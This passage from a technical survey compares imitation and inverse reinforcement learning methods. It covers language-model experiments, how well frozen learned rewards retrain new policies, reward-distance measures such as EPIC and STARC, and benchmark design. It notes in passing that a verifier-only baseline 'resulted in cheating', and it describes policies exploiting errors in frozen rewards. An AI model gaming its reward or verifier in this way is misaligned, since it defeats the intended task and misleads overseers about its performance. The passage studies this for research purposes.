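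For stories, another language model served as the verifier by comparing each story with a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as measured by a different judge. Verifier-only training did slightly better, but more than half its stories were ominous in tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones. Length was again a problem, because a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on it, and the learner's stories swung between long and short. Training was steadier when the discriminator read only short summaries of plot, style and tone.

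### Did the baselines get equal treatment?

| Method | Same demonstrations? | Same starting model? | Same computation? | Same tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARED | yes for SFT and DPO; the judge-score control used only the prompts | yes, from chat model and clone | only for the judge-score control | one setting each for DPO and the control |
| R-AIRL | yes, but SFT made no use of matching answers | yes | no, SFT needs no sampling | three versions of R-AIRL, one of SFT |
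| RARO | yes | yes, except that DPO started from the clone | matched where possible, but RARO also trains a critic | shared settings where possible |
| rePIRL | yes for cloning and SFT with RLOO; RLOO alone had none | yes | 13.3 hours, against 9 for RLOO and 14.6 for PRIME | default settings, or rePIRL's own |
| VARL | yes, except that the verifier-only baseline had none in bug fixing | yes for the reinforcement learning methods | no, VARL also trains a discriminator | three KL strengths for the baseline on two tasks, one for VARL |

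VARL's comparison is the fairest in tuning, because its main baseline was chosen from more settings and still resulted in cheating. In bug fixing, however, verifier-only training never used the human fixes, so some of VARL's advantage in style comes from having more information. A baseline with an explicit penalty for large edits would show whether bug fixing needs a discriminator.

R-AIRL, RARO and rePIRL chose which checkpoints to report, including those of the baselines, by performance on validation problems, which requires correct answers or a judge. PARED avoids this in its main results by always reporting the final checkpoint.

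### Which rewards have met in the same experiment

Of these five studies, only Cai and colleagues compared a discriminator-style reward with a likelihood reward learned from the same demonstrations, and their likelihood reward was the demonstrated-answer kind. None of the five includes the log-ratio reward from a clone, which *Self-Rewarding PPO* and *Beyond Imitation* use. PRIME also uses a log-ratio, but trains it on the verifier's verdicts instead of demonstrations.

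The only ranking method tested was DPO with the demonstration ranked above the model's own answer, which is close to SPIN. PARED and RARO both scored higher than this baseline, though PARED used about twenty times as many of the learner's answers as the baseline. None of the studies used demonstrations ranked by quality, as T-REX does. Only Wu and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL with its correction for the learner's own probabilities. They compared it with cloning and with methods that learn from a verifier, but not with a discriminator trained on the same demonstrations, a clone's log-ratio or a ranking of the demonstrations.

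## Whether a learned reward still works once it is frozen

A policy can imitate well even if its reward is poor. Many of the methods in these comparisons refit the reward while the learner trains, so the reward only has to guide the current learner's next update.

Suppose that, late in training, the learner in the three-answer example gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The demonstrator's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so an ideal discriminator's logit reward is −0.08 for A, 0.18 for B and 0 for C. These rewards are right for this learner, which gives A slightly too often. But a new policy trained on them alone, with an entropy bonus at β = 1, would give A, B and C with probabilities 0.30, 0.38 and 0.32. It would give C, the worst answer, about three times as often as the demonstrator does, because the old learner had already stopped overusing C and the latest reward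 no longer discourages it.

This matters only to someone who wants to reuse the reward.

### Retraining from scratch

The direct test is to freeze the learned reward, discard the learner and train a new policy on the frozen reward. The experimenter then compares the new policy's true reward with the demonstrator's, and ideally with that of a policy trained on the true reward for the same number of steps. The new policy has to start from random parameters, because a policy cloned from the demonstrations could score well with little help from the learned reward. Repeating the test in a changed environment, such as a maze with one wall moved, shows whether the learned reward describes the task or only one way of doing it.

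*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on simulated robots, using a GAIL-style method with 100 demonstrations per robot and five seeds. Training new policies on the final, frozen rewards consistently failed, even in the original environment. The new policy's true score was negative on Ant and levelled off below the demonstrator's on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. The discriminators took only states as input, so dependence on the demonstrator's actions can't explain the failure.

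Older IRL methods, with their costly inner loop, in effect retrained all the time. GAIL and its successors take only small policy steps, and nothing in that procedure checks whether the reward could train a beginner. Sapora and colleagues kept the small steps and added three remedies:

- **A buffer of past behaviour.** The discriminator trains against the behaviour of all earlier learners, not only the latest.
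- **Averaging.** Five discriminators, each paired with its own learner, supply the reward jointly. If one of them gives an absurdly high score to an unfamiliar state, the other four dilute it.
- **Resets.** The program occasionally replaces the learner with an untrained one, less and less often as training goes on, so the discriminator keeps seeing the mistakes of beginners.

The three-answer example shows why a buffer helps. Suppose the buffer holds equal numbers of answers from the learner above and from two earlier stages. One earlier stage gave A, B and C with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the other with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The logit reward is then 0.25 for A, 0 for B and −0.85 for C, and a new policy trained on this reward gives C only 16% of the time.

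To see which remedy mattered most, Sapora and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the states the learner visited.

| Method | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Standard with a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Standard with buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Standard with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All remedies except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
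| All remedies | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Resets helped most. A larger network didn't help, so limited capacity did not explain why the standard reward failed. Retrained policies did much better with all the remedies, although learning was still slow on Walker and Ant.

Sapora and colleagues added a shaping term, searching for a potential Φ that would make new policies learn faster. They measured learning speed with the learned reward because a user wouldn't have the true one. The search trained 64 policies in each of 300 generations, a total of 19,200 shortened training runs, which is practical only with a fast simulator. With the shaping term, policies matched or beat the demonstrator on Hopper and Humanoid. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so at least part of the earlier shortfall came from rewards that were hard to learn from.

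### Rewards that passed in the original environment

*f-IRL* had reported much better results in 2020. Its discriminator estimates how much more often the demonstrator visits a state than the learner does, and the program uses that estimate to adjust a separate network that supplies the reward. When the learner matches the demonstrator, the adjustments stop and the reward keeps its shape, whereas GAIL's becomes flat.

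In the retraining test, new SAC policies trained to convergence on rewards learned from one demonstration. The table gives their true scores as a share of the demonstrator's. The f-IRL rows average three versions of the method, each minimising a different divergence.

| Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, original learner | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL, retrained | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
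| Maximum-entropy IRL, original learner | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, retrained | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The new policies did about as well as the original learners, and better on Ant. HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length, so a survival bonus can't explain the success there.

AIRL's reward failed on HalfCheetah, where retraining on it gave a score of −0.03. But the original AIRL learner had reached only 0.19, so the reward was already poor before it was frozen. On the other three robots, AIRL imitated so badly that the researchers didn't try retraining. They didn't retrain on a GAIL-style reward either, so the experiment doesn't show that such a reward would have failed under the same conditions.

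### Moving the reward to a new environment

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced the best-known transfer test in 2017. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by passing a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, with its two front legs disabled and shrunk for the test. Each score averages five runs.

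In the maze, only AIRL with a reward that depended on the state alone reached the goal consistently. When the reward could also depend on the action, it encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked. The state-only reward also transferred to the disabled ant, where a policy trained on it scored 130.3, or 41% of the 315.5 scored by a policy trained on the true reward.

GAIL's old policy scored −58.8 when it was moved to the disabled ant without further training. This confirms that a policy can transfer less well than a reward, but it does not test GAIL's own reward.

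The paper also proves that if the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that gives the right policy under all possible dynamics must also depend only on the state. This restriction can reduce performance when the true reward also depends on actions. In the ordinary imitation test on HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an unrestricted one.

*f-IRL* repeated the ant test, and its method scored 141.1, slightly less than maximum-entropy IRL's 145.5. The researchers couldn't reproduce AIRL's result, so they used the published score of 130.3. The −29.9 they list for GAIL matches its published score on the maze, not the ant. A second table raises f-IRL's score to 232.5, but that comes from the best seed with up to 50 demonstrations, while the other methods' scores are unchanged from the first table. The fairer figure is 141.1, which is 45% of the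 score with the true reward.

### Rewards that fit only the demonstrated states

A reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same and only the starting point changes. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a point that had five steps to reach a goal at the centre of a plane. The four demonstrations approached the goal along the arms of an X. All the methods learned state-only rewards. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over three seeds (lower is better). Guided cost learning is an earlier maximum-entropy method that estimates the predicted behaviour from samples.

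| Method | Original learner | Retrained, same starts | Retrained, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Guided cost learning trained the policy that imitated the demonstrations best, but its reward was the worst once frozen. The frozen rewards from AIRL and f-IRL passed the test from the original starting points but did worse from new ones. AIRL's reward was high along the X and almost uniformly low elsewhere, so it gave little guidance to a policy starting between the arms. AIRL's results also varied widely across seeds, with an average of 0.53 and a standard error of 0.78.

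The AIRL reward did peak near the goal. When Szot and colleagues trained the new policy for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, it found the peak and ended 0.08 from the goal. The reward therefore marked roughly the right place but gave the policy too little guidance for getting there.

BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. The method updates the policy with PPO on the current reward, measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrated ones, and changes the reward so that the same update would have brought them closer. The reward has to guide the policy wherever it explores, not only near the demonstrations. BC-IRL needs a reinforcement learning algorithm whose policy update is differentiable with respect to the reward, which rules out SAC.

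Szot and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to reach goals inside a small cube, using 100 demonstrations. Retraining in the original setting succeeded 100% of the time with BC-IRL's reward and 96% with AIRL's. In the hardest test, with goals and starting positions well outside the demonstrated region, those rates fell to 78% and 34%. AIRL's original policy succeeded 42% of the time there without retraining, and a cloned policy succeeded 39% of the time. AIRL's overfitted reward was therefore no better than an overfitted policy, and retraining on it may have made performance worse.

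### Learning "common sense" from several tasks

More varied demonstrations can make a reward more general without restricting its inputs. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, split the reward into a known part that defines the task, such as closing a drawer, and an unknown part, which they call common sense, that describes how the robot should behave in any task. In their experiments, common sense was a very simple rule, either to move the hand at a speed of 0.8 or to keep the total size of the motor commands at 3.

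The experiment used an AIRL-style method on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for one robot arm, with five seeds. During training on a single task, the learner came to move at the target speed. A new policy trained on the frozen reward did not, even with the same task and target. It still completed the task every time because it also received the known task reward, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the failure. The correlation between the learned and true common-sense rewards was 0.18.

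That experiment used 60,000 demonstrations. In the next one, Glazer and colleagues used 50,000, spread over five target positions. The frozen reward now worked for new positions, where the retrained arm reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed. On other tasks, the arm reached only 20% to 50%. A policy trained without any common-sense reward reached about 40% in a later test, so the learned reward apparently added nothing on those tasks. More varied demonstrations helped where a larger number had not, but only with the kind of variation they contained.

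Finally, they learned one common-sense reward from six different tasks and tested it on a task that was not among them.

| Reward for the new policy | Speed | Size of commands |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 1.57 |
| Task reward and learned common sense | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| Task reward and true common sense | 0.81 | 2.95 |

The correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88 for speed. These rules are far simpler than what people usually call common sense, and the method needs a correct task reward for every task. Still, an AIRL-style reward that failed when it was learned from one task became useful when it was learned from several.

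### Loop-Free IRL and a weaker test

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers a reward without training it against a learner. The method first clones the demonstrator with a diffusion policy, whose network learns which small changes to an action make it more probable. If the demonstrator maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, those changes also raise Q, so a second network can learn Q from them. The reward is then Q(s, a) − γV(s′), as in IQ-Learn.

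These changes show which actions are better in a given state, but not which states are better. Adding any function b(s) to both Q and V leaves these changes the same but alters the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is shaping. Chen and colleagues choose b to keep rewards small and the values of final states near zero. In theory, the choice of b shouldn't affect the optimal policy, yet leaving b out lowered performance throughout their tests. This fits the evidence from *EvIL* that shaping affects how well a new policy learns in practice.

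New SAC policies trained on the frozen reward reached the goal 98% of the time in the smallest of three mazes, 39% in the medium one and 31% in the largest, with 2,000 demonstrations per maze and five runs. In a separate test on movement tasks, the method achieved 90% of the demonstrator's score on Swimmer, 84% on Walker2d and 83% on Hopper. These figures are for a uniform reference policy. With a different one, Swimmer fell to 66% and Hopper rose to 94%, so the reward depends on what the designer assumes about behaviour without a goal.

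Chen and colleagues also retrained policies in a simulated kitchen, but used a different test for two harder tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into position and turning a pen with a robot hand. For these, they collected equal numbers of good and bad trajectories and measured how often each reward told them apart. This takes much less computation than retraining and can expose a reward that is plainly wrong. One rival method was right only 43% of the time on the block task, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

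Success on this weaker test doesn't show that the reward can train a policy. The test's trajectories are fixed in advance, whereas a new learner searches for whatever scores highest. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, rewards that ranked new pairs almost perfectly still produced policies that often failed. The maze results suggest the same problem, since success fell from 98% in the smallest maze to 31% in the largest, even though the learned reward's correlation with the true reward barely changed (0.83 and 0.84). Training a policy on the true reward would show how much of that drop is due to the larger maze being harder.

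### Why some studies report success and others failure

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies froze different kinds of reward and tested them differently. Making a reward state-only mainly helps when the dynamics change. It doesn't ensure that the final reward can train a new policy from scratch, as the failures reported in *EvIL* and those of guided cost learning show.

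The papers also differed in how much they trained the policy between reward updates. *f-IRL* trained it for ten episodes, whereas the standard method in *EvIL* made a single policy update. More training brings a method closer to the older procedure, in which every reward had to produce a good policy. The optimisers and reward networks differed too, so comparing the two papers doesn't isolate the effect of policy training. The ablation in *EvIL* is better evidence, because resets and averaging changed the result within the same program.

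The choice of checkpoint can also matter. In the three-answer example, a reward frozen when the learner gave 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 would rank A first and B last, while the reward from the later stage ranks B first and A last. An experimenter could retrain from many checkpoints and keep the best, but would need the true reward to identify it. *EvIL* and the common-sense study both tested the final reward, the one a user would have.

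Whether a result counts as a success also depends on the alternatives and the number of steps. AIRL's ant counts as a success at 41% of the score achieved with the true reward because the alternatives didn't move forward at all. AIRL's point on the plane counts as a failure after 5 million steps but as a success after 15 million.

### Rewards frozen by design

Some methods fix the reward before the learner starts. They include most log-ratio rewards from a clone, the support-based rewards in RED and DRIL, SR-Reward, Loop-Free IRL, and ranking-based rewards such as T-REX's. For these methods, ordinary training already tests the frozen reward, provided the learner starts from scratch and not from a clone. Their scores are therefore better evidence about the reward than GAIL's are.

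The disadvantage is that a frozen reward can't correct its own mistakes. Suppose a language model's reference policy gives a bad kind of answer 0.1% of the time, and the frozen reward wrongly scores it 5 while scoring every other answer 1. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the best policy gives the bad answer 5% of the time. At β = 0.5 it does so 75% of the time, and at β = 0.25 almost always. So a mistake that does little harm under a strong KL penalty can dominate the policy's answers under a weaker one. Refitting a discriminator as the bad answer became more common would lower that answer's score, which is how refitting stopped the runaway answer length in PARED.

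Designers can reduce how much a learner exploits a frozen reward by using a stronger KL penalty or stopping early, but both also limit how far the learner can improve on its starting point. They can also train the reward against many learners before freezing it, as *EvIL* does with its resets, so that training already covers the exploits a new policy is likely to find first.

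## What a sound benchmark would need

Most comparisons so far judged a reward by the policy it produced. A policy can score badly because the reward is wrong or because the optimiser failed to maximise a good reward, and the score alone doesn't show which. Retraining from scratch has the same weakness. A benchmark's designers know the true reward, so they can also compare the learned reward with it directly.

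### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because doubling a reward or adding shaping changes its numbers but not its optimal policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes both differences. It first rewrites each reward as

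C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, with S and S′ drawn independently. A potential Φ(s) lowers every reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels it. The term for s′ cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes the remaining constant.

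EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewritten rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Doubling a reward doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Suppose a robot is either in a room or at a charger, and at each step it can move to the other place or stay put. R₁ gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot ends a step at the charger. R₂ is R₁ with shaping, using γ = 0.5 and a potential of 2 at the charger and 0 in the room. R₃ gives a reward of 1 only when the robot moves from the room to the charger.

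| Move | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | C(R₁) and C(R₂) | C(R₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| room to room | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| room to charger | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| charger to room | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| charger to charger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

If all four moves are equally common, the EPIC distance between R₁ and R₂ is 0, whereas correlating the original numbers would put them 0.38 apart. R₃ is 0.53 from R₁. Under R₁ the robot should stay at the charger, but under R₃ it should keep leaving and coming back.

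Several earlier papers compared reward functions by correlating their totals over whole episodes. Gleave and colleagues tested that measure on a simple task with varying starting positions and found a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent reward functions, because shaping changes an episode's total by an amount that depends on where the episode starts.

### Why a small distance can mislead

Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance limits how much true reward a user can lose by optimising the learned reward. The limit is

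16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the optimal policies for the two rewards. If one of those policies makes the same transition at every step, but that transition appears only once in a million samples, K is at least a million and the guarantee is useless.

The distance can be tiny in such a case. Suppose a learned reward is ten standard deviations too high on one transition in a million and correct everywhere else. Its correlation with the true reward is about 0.99995 and the distance is about 0.005, but a learner that finds the faulty transition may repeat it forever.

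Gleave and colleagues built a reward like this, called Mirage, for the maze in which a point has to get around a wall. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, then the true score of new policies trained on that reward, averaged over nine seeds.

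| Reward | Random behaviour | Expert behaviour | Mixture of both | Score of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

On random or expert behaviour, Mirage looks better than either of the rewards that trained good policies. Only a mixture of the two reveals its flaw, because the expert actions get round the wall and the random actions then lead away from the goal. A benchmark should therefore also measure the distance on behaviour from the policy trained on the frozen reward. If the distance rises sharply there, the reward probably has an error that the original sample missed.

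AIRL's original learner scored −5.4 in this maze, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but retraining on its frozen reward failed. The AIRL paper reported success with a state-only reward on the same kind of maze, so a single retraining result is weak evidence.

EPIC also ignores reward scale, which affects any method that uses an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Two rewards at distance zero can therefore produce different policies unless the experimenter puts them on a common scale or tunes β for each.

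### DARD and STARC

EPIC pairs states at random, so the reward network has to score impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room. The network never trained on such transitions, and its outputs for them may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes DARD, which keeps EPIC's structure but draws next states from a model of the environment. DARD removes shaping by averaging over transitions that are at least roughly possible and, like EPIC, removes scale by correlation.

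On a simulated arm that reaches for a target, a reward learned from preferences had a slightly smaller EPIC distance to the true reward (0.165) than one learned from labels (0.182). But the policy trained on the preference reward scored 32.8, while the policy trained on the label reward scored 82.3. The DARD distances, 0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for labels, ranked the two rewards correctly. However, DARD needs a good model of the environment, and Wulfe and colleagues warn that it becomes sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have similar rewards.

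STARC is a family of distances from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*. One version rewrites the reward as

c(R)(s, a, s′) = average over S′ of [ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

V is the value of each state under a fixed policy, such as a random one, and S′ is the next state, drawn from the environment's dynamics. Shaping a reward changes V by exactly the amount that cancels the shaping. Averaging over S′ also removes another irrelevant difference. If an action leads left or right with equal probability, a reward of 1 either way is equivalent to a reward of 2 for left and 0 for right. STARC then divides each rewritten reward by its overall size to remove differences in scale, and measures the distance between the results.

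In environments with finitely many states and actions, a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and vice versa. EPIC offers neither guarantee for this relative loss, because a reward can contain large numbers and still barely distinguish one policy from another. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC.

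STARC is harder to use in large environments. On the simulated arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is zero. The estimates still ranked four rewards in the expected order, so they may help compare rewards but can't show that any one of them is good. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that estimating V can take as much computation as training a policy. They also show that most of EPIC's input may be unavailable. For example, a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between states, but a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400.

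All three distances require a true reward, which language-model studies rarely have. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute on a large set of human judgements. Researchers would still have to establish how close the substitute is to the true reward. If it is within 0.05, and a learned reward is 0.10 from the substitute, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true reward.

### Diagnostic tasks

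A low score on a complicated robot task doesn't show what went wrong. *DERAIL*, which supplied the earlier check for episode-ending bias, also has small tasks that each test one ability.

| Task | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| RiskyPath | whether the method mistakes luck for control, since a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise earns −100 |
| NoisyObs | ignoring 20 random inputs next to two useful ones |
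| Branching | exploration, since only ten correct choices in a row earn any reward |
| Parabola | continuous actions |
| LargestSum | many inputs, here 50 |
| InitShift | starting where the demonstrator never went |
| ProcGoal | reaching goals from unfamiliar positions on a large grid |
| Sort | learning a rule that depends on comparing numbers |

These tasks are quick to run, so the researchers could use 15 seeds. They tested three existing implementations of GAIL and found that two tended to prolong episodes and the third tended to end them. A table that lists only "GAIL" could therefore hide opposite biases. In InitShift, the learner has to choose between two endings that the demonstrator never reached, so the demonstrations themselves can't show which is better, but a ranking could.

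*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a method has learned the purpose of a task. A person demonstrates each task from one fixed arrangement of coloured blocks. The learner then attempts versions that each change one thing: the objects' positions (slightly or completely), colour, shape, number or friction. All episodes of a given task have the same length, so it gives no hint about the goal.

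The table gives average scores with ten demonstrations per task and five seeds, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | As demonstrated | Nudged | Rearranged | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

In tests by Toyer and colleagues, GAIL beat behavioural cloning on every version of the task shown except the one with new colours, and both methods nearly always failed when the blocks were rearranged. Both were trained on images that had been randomly shifted, rotated and recoloured. Without those alterations, cloning beat GAIL by 0.55 to 0.44 in the demonstrated arrangement, so image processing determined which method won. These tests scored the trained policies in the changed versions. Freezing the learned reward and retraining a policy on it in the same versions would show whether the reward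 had captured the purpose of the task better than the original policy had.

### Seeds, averages and intervals

Studies have long used too few training runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. With the three to ten runs that most papers use, the median score varied so much that the worse of two algorithms could easily appear better. They estimated that a reliable median would need 50 to 100 runs.

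"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which needs fewer runs than the median for a reliable estimate. It leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. With ten tasks and ten seeds, that excludes the lowest 25 of 100 scores, so a method could fail completely in 20 runs and still look excellent. A benchmark should therefore also report the plain mean and the share of failed runs.

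A stratified bootstrap shows how uncertain the result is. For each task, a program draws ten scores at random from the ten runs, allowing repeats, and computes the interquartile mean over all tasks. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give a 95% confidence interval. Agarwal and colleagues found that this works well with ten runs per task, but that the intervals are too narrow with three. To compare two methods, the program should bootstrap the difference between them, because overlapping intervals don't show that the methods are equal. The interval applies to new runs on the same tasks, but not to new tasks.

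*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap by default. It allows Student's t intervals, which can be tighter, when the scores are suitably distributed.

Experimenters should decide in advance when to measure performance. Agarwal and colleagues found that one Atari algorithm, CURL, had seemed better than another, DER, because CURL's reported scores were the highest it reached during training. When both were measured the same way, DER scored far above CURL. Several comparisons of imitation methods have the same fault, since they report the best checkpoint or the best of three seeds.

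### What language-model studies need besides

In language-model studies, the choice of test prompts and the judge also introduce error. Suppose a method's win rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and testing on 1,000 prompts adds an error of 1.6 points. A single run then has a total error of about 4.3 points, and more prompts can't bring it below 4. Averaging five runs tested on the same prompts reduces the error to about 2.4 points.

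At least two judges from different developers should compare the answers, and none of them should have produced scores or demonstrations for training. The benchmark should report each judge's results separately, because an average can hide a disagreement about which method is better. Human ratings of a few hundred answers would show whether the judges share a bias.

The study should report average response lengths and length-corrected win rates, as *Self-Rewarding PPO* did. It should also train one policy on a reward that depends only on how closely a response matches the demonstrations in length. If that policy gains as much as the others, the learned rewards may have taught the model little besides length. This control serves the same purpose as the constant reward that did well on some Atari games.

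### A crossed design

A benchmark that changes one factor at a time can miss reversals, such as a reward that works best with human demonstrations and worst with synthetic ones. A crossed design can catch them because it tests every combination of factors.

| Factor | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | discriminator's logit; clone's log-likelihood; clone's log-ratio; maximum-entropy IRL; automatic ranking | 5 |
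| Optimiser | PPO; SAC | 2 |
| Demonstrations | 5, 25 or 100 complete runs | 3 |
| Demonstrator | human; reinforcement learning agent | 2 |
| Treatment of the reward | refitted; frozen | 2 |

This makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 120 combinations, or cells. With ten tasks and ten seeds, the design needs 12,000 final training runs.

The log-ratio differs from the log-likelihood only if its reference is not the uniform policy. A checkpoint from halfway through cloning could serve as the reference. The three budgets cover the range where GAIL easily beat cloning and the range where cloning caught up.

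People must be able to perform the tasks. This rules out most of the standard simulated running robots, such as the cheetah, because nobody can control them joint by joint. Driving, navigation and handling objects are more suitable. The human and machine demonstrators should also be about equally good. In the door task that Orsini and colleagues used, the machine demonstrations were much better than the human ones, so differences in the results could come from either the source of the demonstrations or their quality. Stopping the demonstrating agent's training when it reaches average human performance would separate the two effects.

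The fairness conditions, including absorbing states and a fixed allowance of practice, apply to every cell. The design also needs baselines outside the grid. Ordinary cloning and cloning that predicts several actions at once each take 600 runs, with one set for every combination of demonstrator and budget. A constant reward and the true reward each take 200 runs, for a total of 1,600 baseline runs.

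### Cells with no natural version

Some combinations don't produce a distinct method. Refitting a clone's log-likelihood to the same demonstrations yields the same reward, and refitting a ranking by placing the demonstrations above the learner's latest runs turns it into a discriminator. A benchmark should leave their cells in the results table empty, as *DERAIL* does when an algorithm can't run on a task. A score of zero would penalize a method for a design choice, and inventing a version to fill the cell would test a method nobody proposed.

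If both likelihood rewards and the ranking reward exist only in frozen form, 36 cells are empty and 84 remain, which reduces the final runs to 8,400. Averages over all of a method's cells would then be misleading, because some methods would have no runs in the harder or easier conditions. The benchmark should compare two methods only on the cells they share.

For the discriminator and IRL, the frozen cells can reuse the rewards from the refitted runs, with one new policy trained on each reward. Learning each of those rewards already took a full run's worth of practice, and the benchmark should report this next to the frozen cells' scores.

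### Matching the information in rankings

Human rankings would give the ranking-based method more information than the others. In the main grid, it should therefore rank its own noisy runs, as D-REX does, and the interaction with the environment needed to produce them should count towards its allowance.

A separate experiment can give every method human rankings. Cloning could copy only the top-ranked half of the demonstrations, and a discriminator could treat the bottom half as negative examples. If T-REX still did better, its advantage would be due to how it uses the rankings.

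### Tuning without the true reward

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained two Atari algorithms about 108,000 times while varying 12 kinds of setting. The best settings for one algorithm mostly suited the other, but they mostly didn't carry over from a short training budget to a long one, and they carried over least from one game to another. These agents learned from a known reward, but the result suggests a benchmark should tune separately for each cell and task.

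With 25 random settings each, the full grid would need 120 × 10 × 25 = 30,000 tuning runs, in addition to the 12,000 final runs. A million steps of GAIL on Hopper took 44 minutes in an earlier comparison. At that rate, all 42,000 runs would take 100 machines about 13 days, or longer if PPO needed more steps.

The best criterion Hussenot and colleagues found for choosing settings, state divergence, doesn't use the true reward. But it would penalise a ranking method for doing better than the demonstrator, since a robot that runs faster visits different states. A second criterion could choose, for each task, the setting with the highest average true reward on the other nine. This is realistic because a user might have true rewards for other tasks, though settings may transfer poorly between tasks. Both criteria can use the same tuning runs, and if the order of the methods depends on the criterion,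 it isn't secure.

### What to cut first

The middle demonstration budget should be the first thing cut, which would reduce the 84 possible cells to 56. The smallest and largest budgets would still show whether the ranking changes, though not where between them it does. The second optimiser could then run on three tasks instead of ten, which is enough to detect a large reversal. Together, these cuts leave 3,640 final runs and 9,100 tuning runs, a total close to the number of final runs in the full grid.

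The benchmark should keep human demonstrations and frozen rewards, because both have overturned conclusions before. Reducing the seeds to three would save more but make the intervals unreliable.

A language-model version of the benchmark has to be much smaller. Comparing five frozen rewards across two sources of demonstrations and two tasks, with a single optimiser and five training runs per combination, takes 100 final runs.

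### Shared settings or the authors' own

Researchers who propose a method may reasonably object that identical settings handicap it. RED, DRIL and GMMIL worked with their original optimisers but failed with SAC. Orsini and colleagues found that the part of AIRL's discriminator that uses the learner's action probabilities did considerable harm, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. A benchmark that runs every method in the same program can therefore measure how well each reward suits that program.

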